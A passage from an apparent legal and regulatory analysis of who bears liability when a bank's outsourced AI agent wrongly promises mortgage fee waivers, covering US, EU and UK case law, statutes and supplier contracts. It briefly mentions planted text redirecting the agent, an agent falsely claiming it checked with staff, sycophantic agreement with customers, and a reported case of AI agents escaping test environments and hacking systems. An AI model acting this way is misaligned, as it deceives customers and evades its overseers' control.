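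The claim against the integrator is therefore arguable but weak, and the claim against the model provider is even weaker. French law is more favourable to the customer. The civil code has no general bar on recovering financial loss, and since 2006 France's highest court has let people sue over a breach of a contract they weren't party to if the breach harmed them. A French customer could therefore base a claim on the integrator's breach of its contract with the bank, but a 2024 ruling lets the integrator invoke that contract's liability limits against her.

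### Mobley v. Workday

The main American exception comes from employment law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Her reasoning ran as follows:

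1. The federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that an outside company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it, such as hiring.
3. Mobley plausibly alleged that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.
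4. What matters is the function the employer delegated, not whether a person or software performs it.
5. Workday could therefore be directly liable as an employer.

The legal agent in this reasoning is Workday, a company, so the ruling doesn't conflict with the principle that software cannot be a legal agent. Lin also considered a supplier that secretly designed its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so they would not be discriminating intentionally. If the supplier were not liable either, it appeared that nobody would be.

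Lin also limited who counts as an employer's agent. A software company does not become one merely because an employer uses its spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove those over forty, nor does an email provider become one by delivering the rejections. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him proceed with his claims that the software disproportionately affected protected groups.

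On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for age discrimination, which let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 it argued that the age-discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from unintentional discrimination, as two federal appeals courts had held, HR Dive reported. The argument did not end the case, and Lin refused to allow an immediate appeal of the issue, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

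A ruling on June 22, 2026 strengthened the applicants' position under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Workday can be liable for its own part in the hiring process whether or not its customers are liable.

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse to certify further classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined, and that recruiters decided whom to reject. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that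 Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Whether Mobley helps a bank's customer

Mobley won the right to continue his case because of what Congress wrote in the statutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends the ruling, arguing that "agent" in these statutes has its common-law meaning, which requires the principal to have a right to control the agent. Such a right is hard to show for Workday's customers, who cannot inspect its decision rules. Lin had treated their lack of tight control as a reason to hold Workday separately liable. Chang answers that employers keep enough control because they can switch off features, audit results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract.

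A bank often has more control than that, since it sets the AI agent's policies and can monitor its conversations. It has also delegated a traditional function, answering customers' questions, so the integrator has a fair chance of qualifying as the bank's legal agent.

But this would do little for the mortgage customers. The rules against negligent misrepresentation contain no phrase like "any agent" that gives the integrator the bank's duties. At common law, a legal agent is liable for its own torts only if it owed the victim a duty, so the customer would still face the financial-loss rule. If the integrator were the bank's legal agent, its promise would bind the bank, but the integrator would not normally be a party to the contract if the customer knew it was acting for the bank.

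The gap that worried Lin is also smaller here, because the bank can be liable for a false statement about its fee even if it didn't know of the statement or intend to mislead anyone. A court would therefore have less reason to extend the law to hold the integrator liable.

Mobley's reasoning applies better when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations treat a company as a creditor if it regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms of the credit. A supplier whose AI agent rejects applicants could count as one, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers unintentional disparities.

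Chang would distinguish suppliers by how much their product influences the decision. A supplier is an agent if its recommendations are almost always followed, even when an employee formally makes the final decision. A company that publishes a model for others to run is outside the theory, because nobody has delegated anything to it. Providers that run the model themselves and charge for access are harder to classify. Their model may generate the decision, but the bank has delegated the task to the integrator and may not know which model is involved.

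### Is an AI system a product?

Product liability lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer she has never dealt with. Under strict product liability, she has to prove that a defect injured her but not that the manufacturer was careless. American courts traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, and software companies argued that they provided a service.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court considered whether an app built on a language model counts as a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app, and she alleged that the app's design was defective. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company replied that software is not a tangible good. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed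 nearly all her claims to proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations.

The court also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology to the app's design, provided infrastructure essential to running it and "substantially participated in integrating its models". Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on the allegations.

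A component maker is generally liable if the component itself is defective, or if it substantially participates in integrating the component and the integration makes the product defective. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) describes how Character.AI's technology began inside Google, which later licensed it back and hired key engineers. A typical model provider is further removed from the finished product than Google was. If it only sells an integrator access to a general-purpose model, it can argue that it had no part in the integration.

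*Garcia* is part of a wider trend. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* reports that courts increasingly allow product liability claims over social media, ride-hailing apps and chatbots. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats *Garcia* as an extension of the social media rulings, in which courts considered how a platform's features work rather than whether the platform is tangible. Most of these rulings allow a claim to proceed without finding that the product was defective.

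Even if every American court treated AI agents as products, the mortgage customers would gain nothing. Strict product liability generally covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself. It also covers financial losses that follow from such harm, such as wages lost during a hospital stay, but not a $1,200 fee on its own. The distinction between design and expression in *Garcia* would be a second problem, since the customers are complaining about what the AI agent told them.

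An airline passenger might have a better claim. Suppose the airline's AI agent tells her that the meals contain no peanuts, and she eats one and has a severe allergic reaction. She has suffered a physical injury, and she could argue that the defect is in the system, which invents answers about allergens, rather than in the opinion it expressed.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, establishes that software is a product, including AI systems, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Member states must implement the directive by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification can make one count as new.

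A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault. The maker of a defective component can also be liable if the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration, so an injured customer could claim against both the integrator and the model provider. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant shows that her claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

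These rules would spare the customer many of the problems of proof that a bank faces against its suppliers, but only for certain kinds of harm. The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the claimant does not use professionally. Its preamble expressly excludes purely financial loss, privacy violations, and discrimination. A customer could have a claim under the directive if an AI agent wrongly deleted her family photographs, but not if it wrongly promised to waive her mortgage fee.

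The better view is that an AI agent's tendency to produce false answers is a defect in how it works, although a supplier could argue that a false answer is only information. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. An AI agent differs from a newspaper, however, because it produces the answer itself rather than printing what someone wrote.

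The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have come closer to helping the mortgage customers. It dealt with claims based on fault and did not exclude financial loss. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced the AI's output, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

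The withdrawal matters less for bank customers than it might seem. The proposal would have made causation easier to prove, but national law would still have decided whether the integrator owed the customer a duty. Courts could have ordered disclosure only for systems that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and most customer-service agents do not. Europeans who have lost only money therefore still depend on national law.

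### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The statute applies to model providers, integrators and deploying firms, but it does not give customers a new claim against them. An airline in California could not argue that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, the argument the tribunal attributed to Air Canada.

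Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. A model provider cannot argue that its model decided to promise a waiver, but it can argue that it could not have foreseen that an integrator would let the model answer questions from an old fee schedule, or that the bank should have replaced the schedule.

It will sometimes be hard to tell the permitted argument, that the error was unforeseeable, from the forbidden one, that the AI is to blame. "Nobody could have predicted this answer" is a claim about foreseeability, but it can amount to blaming the AI. Courts could ask whether the general kind of error was foreseeable. A company that sells language models knows that they sometimes invent facts, even if it could not predict a particular false statement about a mortgage.

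The statute does not set anyone's share of the fault or change the financial-loss rule. If a customer could not sue the integrator in 2025 because it owed her no duty, she still cannot sue it.

### Dividing a loss among defendants

If the bank and the integrator are *jointly* liable for the same loss, the customer can collect the whole amount from either of them, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. English law works this way, and the court sets the contribution according to each party's responsibility. American states differ. California keeps joint liability for financial losses in negligence cases. In Florida, each careless defendant generally pays only its own share. In Texas, a defendant is usually jointly liable only if it bears more than 50% of the responsibility.

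The difference matters most when one defendant has no money. Suppose the mortgage customers win $216,000 for misrepresentation, a court finds both the bank and the integrator at fault, and the integrator is bankrupt. The bank would then have to pay:

| State | Bank 40% at fault | Bank 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| California | $216,000 | $216,000 |
| Texas | $86,400 | $216,000 |
| Florida | $86,400 | $129,600 |

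The customers bear whatever the bank does not pay. In Florida, with the bank 40% at fault, they would lose $129,600 of their award, or $540 for each of the 240 who had a claim. They could avoid this by suing the bank for breaking a binding promise instead, because it would then owe the full amount no matter who else was careless.

Contribution rules usually divide a loss only between parties that are each liable to the customer. If the integrator owed the customer no duty, the bank generally can't claim a contribution from the integrator, however careless the integrator was. The financial-loss rule therefore protects the integrator from the bank as well as from the customer, unless the bank has negotiated a contractual right to recover the loss.

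### What legal scholars would change

Several scholars think the law should hold suppliers liable more directly. Kolt would allocate liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to compensate for it. He would consider who had the results of safety tests and who could alter the AI agent. He is wary of a rule based on how closely a company controlled the AI agent, because a company could then reduce its liability by controlling it less.

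Kolt's two factors can point to different companies. A small integrator might be able to prevent a false answer about fees but be unable to compensate the customer, while a large model provider could easily pay but has never seen the bank's fee schedule. Kolt does not say which factor should take priority. If resources were given much weight, the largest model providers would in effect insure every business that uses their models, and would presumably raise their prices to cover this.

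He also warns that holding specialized AI agents to a higher standard of care could discourage large, careful developers from building them and leave the work to smaller companies with less money for safety. The higher standard seems natural because a mortgage specialist should know more about mortgages than a general assistant does.

Gabison and Xian trust contracts more, once the law has settled who is initially liable. This works for banks and integrators, which negotiate with each other, but the customer takes no part. If the law initially made only the bank liable, a contract between the bank and the integrator would not help her if the bank failed.

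Desai and Riedl emphasize software design more than Kolt does, but the two approaches are compatible if courts treat the available technical controls as evidence of what a careful supplier would have done. An integrator that could have blocked waivers with a few lines of code would then struggle to defend its decision not to.

Chang's test is based on who made the decision. It gives a clearer answer than Kolt's but covers fewer cases. It suits cases where an AI agent rejects a loan application, but is less useful when the agent misinforms customers who then make the decision themselves, as happened with the 300 mortgage customers.

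### The mortgage customers against the suppliers

In the first version of the example, in which no outsider interferes, the customers' only realistic claim against the integrator is for negligent misrepresentation. They would have to persuade a court to follow *Glanzer* and prove that the integrator was careless. If the AI agent promised waivers because it tended to agree with customers, and the integrator had no filter for such promises, the customers have a reasonable case for the $216,000 in losses. If the bank had left an old fee schedule in place, the integrator may have done nothing wrong. The model provider would probably not be liable in either case, because it owed the customers no duty and did not know the bank's fees.

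In the second version, an outsider planted the text that led to the false statement. The integrator could still be liable if it carelessly left the AI agent open to a known kind of attack, but the duty problem remains. AB 316 would not stop the integrator from blaming the outsider, because that argument concerns another party's fault, not the AI's autonomy. The EU directive is stricter and does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party exploits a weakness that made the product defective. But the mortgage customers could not rely on it, because it does not cover the kinds of harm they suffered.

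The answer could change if the AI agent had real power over waivers and refused them more often to older customers. A waiver changes the terms of a loan, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits age discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. Those customers could argue that the integrator was a creditor because it regularly took part in setting those terms. This claim would not require them to show that the integrator had promised them anything or owed them a duty of care in negligence.

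## When a regulator can act against the supplier

A regulator, unlike a customer, can act against a supplier without showing that the supplier owed anyone a duty of care. But it needs a statute that gives it power over the supplier, and legislators wrote most financial statutes with banks in mind. The British regulators had no such power over SABIS, TSB's supplier. The United States, the European Union and Britain have each extended some regulatory powers to cover suppliers, with quite different results.

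### The Bank Service Company Act

Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, partly so that examiners could follow the bookkeeping that American banks were beginning to send to outside computer centers. Section 7(c) of the Act, now in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, covers certain services that someone else performs for a bank "by contract or otherwise". The bank's regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify the regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

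The services covered by the Act, as listed in the U.S. Code, include sorting checks, calculating interest, mailing statements and "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Except for taking deposits, they also include anything the Federal Reserve had allowed bank holding companies to do by November 1999, such as servicing loans and processing financial data. An AI agent that answers questions about mortgage accounts would almost certainly be covered. The Act has no minimum size, so it applies even to an integrator with one small client bank.

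Regulators have also used the Act to put duties directly on suppliers. Since 2022, a supplier of covered services has had to tell its client banks as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that materially disrupts or degrades those services for four hours or more. An integrator would usually not have to report an AI agent that stays online but gives wrong answers.

The power to punish a supplier is less clear than the power to examine it. Section 7(d) lets the agencies issue the orders they need to carry out the Act, but does not mention fines. The agencies rely instead on the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets them fine an "institution-affiliated party". A bank's legal agent automatically counts as one, but an independent contractor counts only if it knowingly or recklessly took part in a violation or an unsafe practice that harmed the bank or was likely to. If the integrator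 is the bank's legal agent, a regulator may be able to fine it without proving recklessness, though its status would make little difference to the mortgage customers.

### Lender Processing Services and MERSCORP

The agencies used these powers in April 2011, after the American foreclosure crisis, against Lender Processing Services (LPS), which handled defaulted mortgages for many banks and signed court documents on their behalf. In the consent order, the OCC and three other agencies alleged that LPS employees signed sworn statements about what borrowers owed, often without the personal knowledge or review of the records that they claimed. The agencies also alleged that employees signed documents without authority and that LPS failed to add enough staff as foreclosures rose. An AI agent that tells a customer it has checked with the mortgage team when it has not would be making a similar false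 claim.

LPS neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to hire an independent consultant to review three years of documents, and then reimburse borrowers or banks for any financial injury the review found. It also had to set out which legal duties were its own and which belonged to the banks.

In January 2017 the Federal Reserve (2017) announced that LPS's successor, ServiceLink, would satisfy the review requirement by paying a $65 million fine. The money went to the Treasury, not to borrowers. The FDIC's copy of the penalty order shows that the agencies cited both the Bank Service Company Act and the Federal Deposit Insurance Act.

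MERSCORP ran an electronic registry of about 31 million active mortgages for some 5,000 member companies. Its subsidiary MERS appeared in local land records as the lenders' representative and acted through "certifying officers", who were mostly the members' own employees. The OCC and four other agencies found that the two companies had supervised this system poorly and had too few staff and controls. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings, but the agencies required them to keep track of who could sign for MERS and to improve the data that members submitted. An integrator similarly depends on the fee schedules its client banks upload, and regulators could expect it to check those schedules.

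Regulators also issued orders against 14 large mortgage servicers that April, so action against the suppliers did not replace action against the banks.

The two cases are helpful but limited precedents for AI agents. LPS and MERS were institution-affiliated parties because they acted as legal agents for banks. Both consented to the agencies' orders, so no court tested the agencies' powers. The agencies also relied on "unsafe or unsound" practices, a phrase they have since narrowed. False court documents would still violate the law, but poor staffing at a supplier might no longer be enough for the agencies to act.

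### The model provider behind the integrator

The Bank Service Company Act does not mention subcontractors, but a regulator that wanted to examine a model provider could argue that the Act covers the performance of a service, whoever does the work. The bank has its customers' questions answered "by contract or otherwise", and the model generates the answers. If the Act did not cover subcontractors, banks could avoid examination of part of the work by adding a company between themselves and the model provider, and section 7(d) lets regulators issue orders to prevent evasion.

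The provider would reply that it performs no work for the bank. It sells the integrator access to a general-purpose model, much as a power company sells electricity, and may not know that the bank exists. The duty to notify the regulator also seems to assume a contract between the bank and the company that does the work.

No court appears to have settled how much of the provider's work a regulator can examine. The regulator has a reasonable case for examining what the provider does for this AI agent, such as how it stores conversations and announces new versions. It has a much weaker case for examining how the provider trained the model. In practice, it would probably first ask the bank or the integrator for the records.

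### The service-provider rule in consumer finance

The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by "service providers" as well as by the firms they serve. Its definition of a service provider, which FindLaw reproduces, covers anyone who provides a material service in connection with a consumer financial product, including by helping to design, operate or maintain it. The CFPB (2016) said in a bulletin that it also supervises service providers, including those that serve a substantial number of small banks.

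For several years the CFPB pursued banks, such as Capital One, for selling add-on products misleadingly. In 2015 it acted directly against two vendors of these products for the first time, according to American Banker's *In a First, CFPB Targets Source of Add-Ons It Finds Dubious*. One of them, Affinion, sold identity-theft protection to banks' customers, usually for $6.95 to $15.99 a month. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2015), Affinion and its partners charged full fees on at least 73,000 accounts without providing the full credit monitoring or credit reports they had promised.

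According to the complaint, Affinion also judged employees who took cancellation calls mainly on how many customers they talked out of cancelling, and paid bonuses for a high rate of these "saves". Employees allegedly told callers that the insurance covered "any" or "all" expenses of identity theft, when it had significant exclusions. Integrators that charge per resolved conversation have a similar incentive.

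Affinion settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the CFPB's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2015), it set aside $6,756,025 for refunds and paid a $1.9 million penalty. The refunds covered undelivered services, not the misleading phone calls, but Affinion also had to cancel a current customer's service immediately when asked. The other vendor, Intersections, agreed to a $1.2 million penalty and about $55,000 in refunds. The CFPB's *Intersections, Inc* page describes the company's conduct as unfairly charging customers for benefits they did not receive.

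An integrator would probably count as a service provider, since its AI agent helps operate the bank's mortgage service. The CFPB could then accuse it of deception without proving that it was careless. The CFPB had an easier case against Affinion, however, because Affinion also sold its own financial products.

A model provider has a better defense. The definition excludes a company that merely offers "a support service of a type provided to businesses generally", which fairly describes access to a general-purpose model. The provider would find this exception harder to claim if it had helped adapt the model for mortgage questions. In 2022 the CFPB took a similar view of a neighboring exception for advertising space, deciding that digital marketers who help choose which customers see an advertisement usually do more than sell space. It withdrew that interpretation in May 2025, in *Interpretive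 Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

The CFPB has also reduced its enforcement, so an integrator may face more risk from other authorities. State attorneys general can enforce the 2010 Act, and its limits on suing national banks do not protect a bank's suppliers. A state could sue the integrator over a false statement about a mortgage fee even where it could not bring the same claim against the bank. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against an integrator or a model provider for its own deceptive practices.

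### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU since January 17, 2025. It does not apply to airlines. DORA governs how financial firms handle technology risk, including risk from suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT). Its definition of ICT services includes almost any digital service that a supplier provides continuously, so it covers a third-party AI agent.

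A firm that buys such a service stays fully responsible for its legal obligations. DORA also requires every contract to describe the service, state whether the supplier may subcontract it, say where the data will be, set service levels and let the firm terminate. The supplier must help with an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include precise performance targets, a duty to report problems, rights of access and audit, and a transition period for leaving. A European bank can tell the integrator that the law requires these terms, most of which an American bank has to negotiate for.

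The rules differ for human call centers. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority published new guidelines for non-ICT services, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). A bank that replaces an outside call center with an AI agent would therefore move from those guidelines to DORA, even if its customers ask the same questions.

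DORA's main innovation is direct oversight of critical suppliers. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets decide which suppliers are critical. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they started with the registers in which financial firms list their ICT contracts. They then considered how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its clients are, whether those clients rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

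The first list, from November 18, 2025, has 19 companies:

- cloud, software and computing companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP;
- consultants and outsourcing companies: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services;
- telecommunications and data-center companies: Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion and Orange;
- financial data and technology companies: Bloomberg, FIS and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business.

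No specialist AI developer is on the EU's list of critical ICT providers under DORA. But TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* notes that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to language models. If an integrator rents an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, as Parloa can, the overseers may be able to inspect how Microsoft hosts the model, though probably not how OpenAI trained it. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) suggests that the authorities may also reach unlisted companies by checking how listed ones manage their subcontractors.

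One of the three authorities leads oversight of each listed company. It can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If the company obstructs it, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of $36.5 billion, the penalty could reach $1 million a day, or about $180 million over six months.

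The authority cannot fine a company simply for rejecting a recommendation. It can publicize the refusal, and as a last resort national regulators can make banks suspend or end their use of the service. Regulators will hesitate to do this if hundreds of banks depend on the supplier, because the banks' customers would suffer too. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports that control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

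Dedicated AI developers may be the next to come under direct oversight. Officials who met in Paris on December 2, 2026 indicated that this was likely, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) reports the same expectation. It is still only an expectation because DORA requires the authorities to assess each company against the criteria first.

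### Britain's critical third parties

Britain's regime also covers only the most important suppliers, but the government selects them. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the company together.

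On November 17, 2026, the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other companies as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock and Bloomberg supply financial firms with investment software and market data, and neither specializes in developing language models.

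A designated company has to manage its risks, test its resilience, report serious incidents and assess itself every year. Most of these duties apply only to services whose failure could threaten the financial system. If the Treasury designated a cloud company because banks store their accounts with it, a language model the company also rents out for customer service might be exempt from most of them. The regulators can investigate the company, give it directions and censure it publicly. Their strongest sanction is to restrict or ban its services to financial firms, not to fine it.

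### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies in every industry. It mainly distinguishes between the *provider* of an AI system, which develops it or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it professionally. With a standard product, the integrator is the provider of the AI agent and the bank is the deployer. The company that trained the model has separate duties as the provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

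A bank that commissions a custom AI agent and launches it under its own name could count as the provider from the start. This changes little for an ordinary customer-service agent, because most of the Act's obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems. The provider must still make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The Act classifies an AI agent by its intended purpose, not by the size of the loss in a particular case. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, because a mistake can shut someone out of an essential service. The credit category excludes fraud detection. Answering customers' questions is not on the list, even though a wrong answer about a mortgage can cost a customer more than a rejected application for a small loan.

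Under Article 25, a deployer such as a bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a bank buys an AI agent to answer questions about mortgages and then instructs it to decide which callers can afford one. The bank has turned the agent into a credit-scoring system and takes on the provider's duties, which include risk management, technical documentation, logging, accuracy and human oversight. The integrator must help by providing information and access unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A few new lines in the agent's standing instructions could cause this change, so a bank should have its lawyers review them.

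Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, and the main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI; the Commission's powers over general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
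| December 2, 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The model provider's duties matter to a bank even when the AI agent is not high-risk. The provider must give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can do and where it fails. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A bank that buys from an integrator has no direct right to the documentation, so its contract should require the integrator to pass on the relevant parts.

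Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These powers cover a provider's duties for its model, so the Commission would treat a false statement about one bank's fees only as evidence of a wider failure.

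### The argument over direct supervision

Supporters of direct supervision point first to concentration: many integrators rent models from the same few developers, so a fault in one model can appear at many banks at once. Suppose an update causes the AI agents at each of 100 banks to invent ten fee waivers a week. Each bank would see only its own ten faulty conversations and may blame its own documents, but a regulator with access to the provider could see all 1,000.

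Some evidence suggests that suppliers already cause a large share of banks' technology problems. According to the first annual DORA report, third parties caused a third of ICT failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts their share of cyber incidents at euro-area banks at about one in five. The two figures measure different things and neither is specific to AI, so they support closer attention to suppliers in general more than a special regime for model developers.

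A stronger argument for letting regulators act against suppliers is that a regulator can make a large developer reveal information when a small bank cannot. Only the model provider knows how it trained the model, what its safety tests found and what it is about to change. One examination by the regulator could also replace a hundred separate audits of the same integrator, most of which would cover the same questions.

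Opponents doubt that regulators have the staff. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, the EU authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each company on the list. Employees of national regulators join the examination teams, so the total is higher, but supervising AI developers would add work that few bank examiners know how to do. Even Anthropic overlooked one of its test incidents at first, and an examiner on a two-week visit would depend heavily on what the company chose to show.

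Scope is another difficulty. Banking is only a small part of a large model provider's business, and a financial regulator has no obvious reason to supervise how the provider serves schools or film studios. DORA and the British regime also aim mainly at outages and security failures, so an overseer could examine a provider's data centers without checking whether its models offer fee waivers that don't exist.

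Selecting suppliers by size creates another gap, because it favors supervising a large model provider and leaves out a small integrator, even though the integrator, not the provider, knows the bank's fees. The Bank Service Company Act, by contrast, clearly covers the small integrator but may not cover the provider.

Finally, a bank might check its supplier less carefully if it believes a regulator has already done so. Legislators anticipated this risk. PayTechLaw notes that oversight under DORA does not change financial firms' own responsibility, and British rules forbid a designated supplier to suggest that its status means official approval. These rules preserve the bank's legal duty, but its purchasing managers may still be reassured by knowing that a supplier is supervised.

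The case for supervising a model provider is strongest for matters that a bank cannot check itself, such as how the provider secures its models, announces changes and reports incidents. The bank is better placed than any examiner of the provider to test whether an AI agent states a mortgage fee correctly.

### What a regulator could do in the mortgage example

Suppose the bank is an American national bank and no outsider interferes. The OCC could examine the integrator and perhaps order it to improve its testing. To fine the integrator, the OCC would have to show that it was the bank's legal agent or had acted knowingly or recklessly. An integrator that had seen the false waivers in its own logs and said nothing could be fined under the second test. The CFPB or a state attorney general could instead allege deception by a service provider and seek the $360,000 in fees for the customers. They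 would have little reason to pursue the integrator instead of the bank if the bank had left an old fee schedule in place.

If the bank were in the EU, financial regulators would deal mainly with the bank. The integrator would probably be too small for direct oversight under DORA, and the AI agent would not be high-risk under the AI Act.

If an outsider planted the text, the suppliers' security becomes a regulatory matter as well. In the United States, the integrator would have to notify the bank if the attack materially degraded the service for at least four hours. It is unclear whether 500 false answers spread over several weeks would meet that test. In the EU, the integrator would have to help the bank deal with the incident on the terms in their contract, and the bank would have to report the incident to its regulator if it counted as major.

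## How contracts and insurance divide the loss

To recover its losses, the bank depends mainly on its contract with the integrator, and the integrator depends on its own contract with the model provider. A regulator's order that the integrator improve its testing does not compensate the bank. In both contracts, the supplier's standard terms leave most of the risk with the buyer. Insurance may cover some of the remaining loss, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

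### What suppliers promise

Published terms are a starting point, because large banks negotiate. Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement* (2026) lets an order form override any other term if it does so explicitly. A small bank may have to accept the standard version.

Sierra promises that its platform will work substantially as its documentation describes, but makes no such promise about what an AI agent tells customers. The deploying firm accepts that answers may be inaccurate or incomplete, and takes responsibility for evaluating them before relying on them. A bank can evaluate an answer first when the AI drafts a letter for an employee to check. In a live chat, the customer reads the answer as soon as it appears, so the bank can only test the agent beforehand and review samples of its answers afterward.

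Intercom, which sells a customer-service AI agent named Fin, gives no warranty or indemnity for Fin's answers. (An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, usually from a third party's claim.) Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* (2025) counts Fin as available whenever it can generate text responses, even if every fee it states is wrong.

Model providers offer similar terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaim any warranty that answers are accurate and require business customers to tell their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. An integrator that builds on Anthropic's models must therefore pass on this general warning, but such warnings do little to protect a bank in court.

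| Supplier | Promise about quality | Claims it covers | Cap on its liability |
|---|---|---|---|
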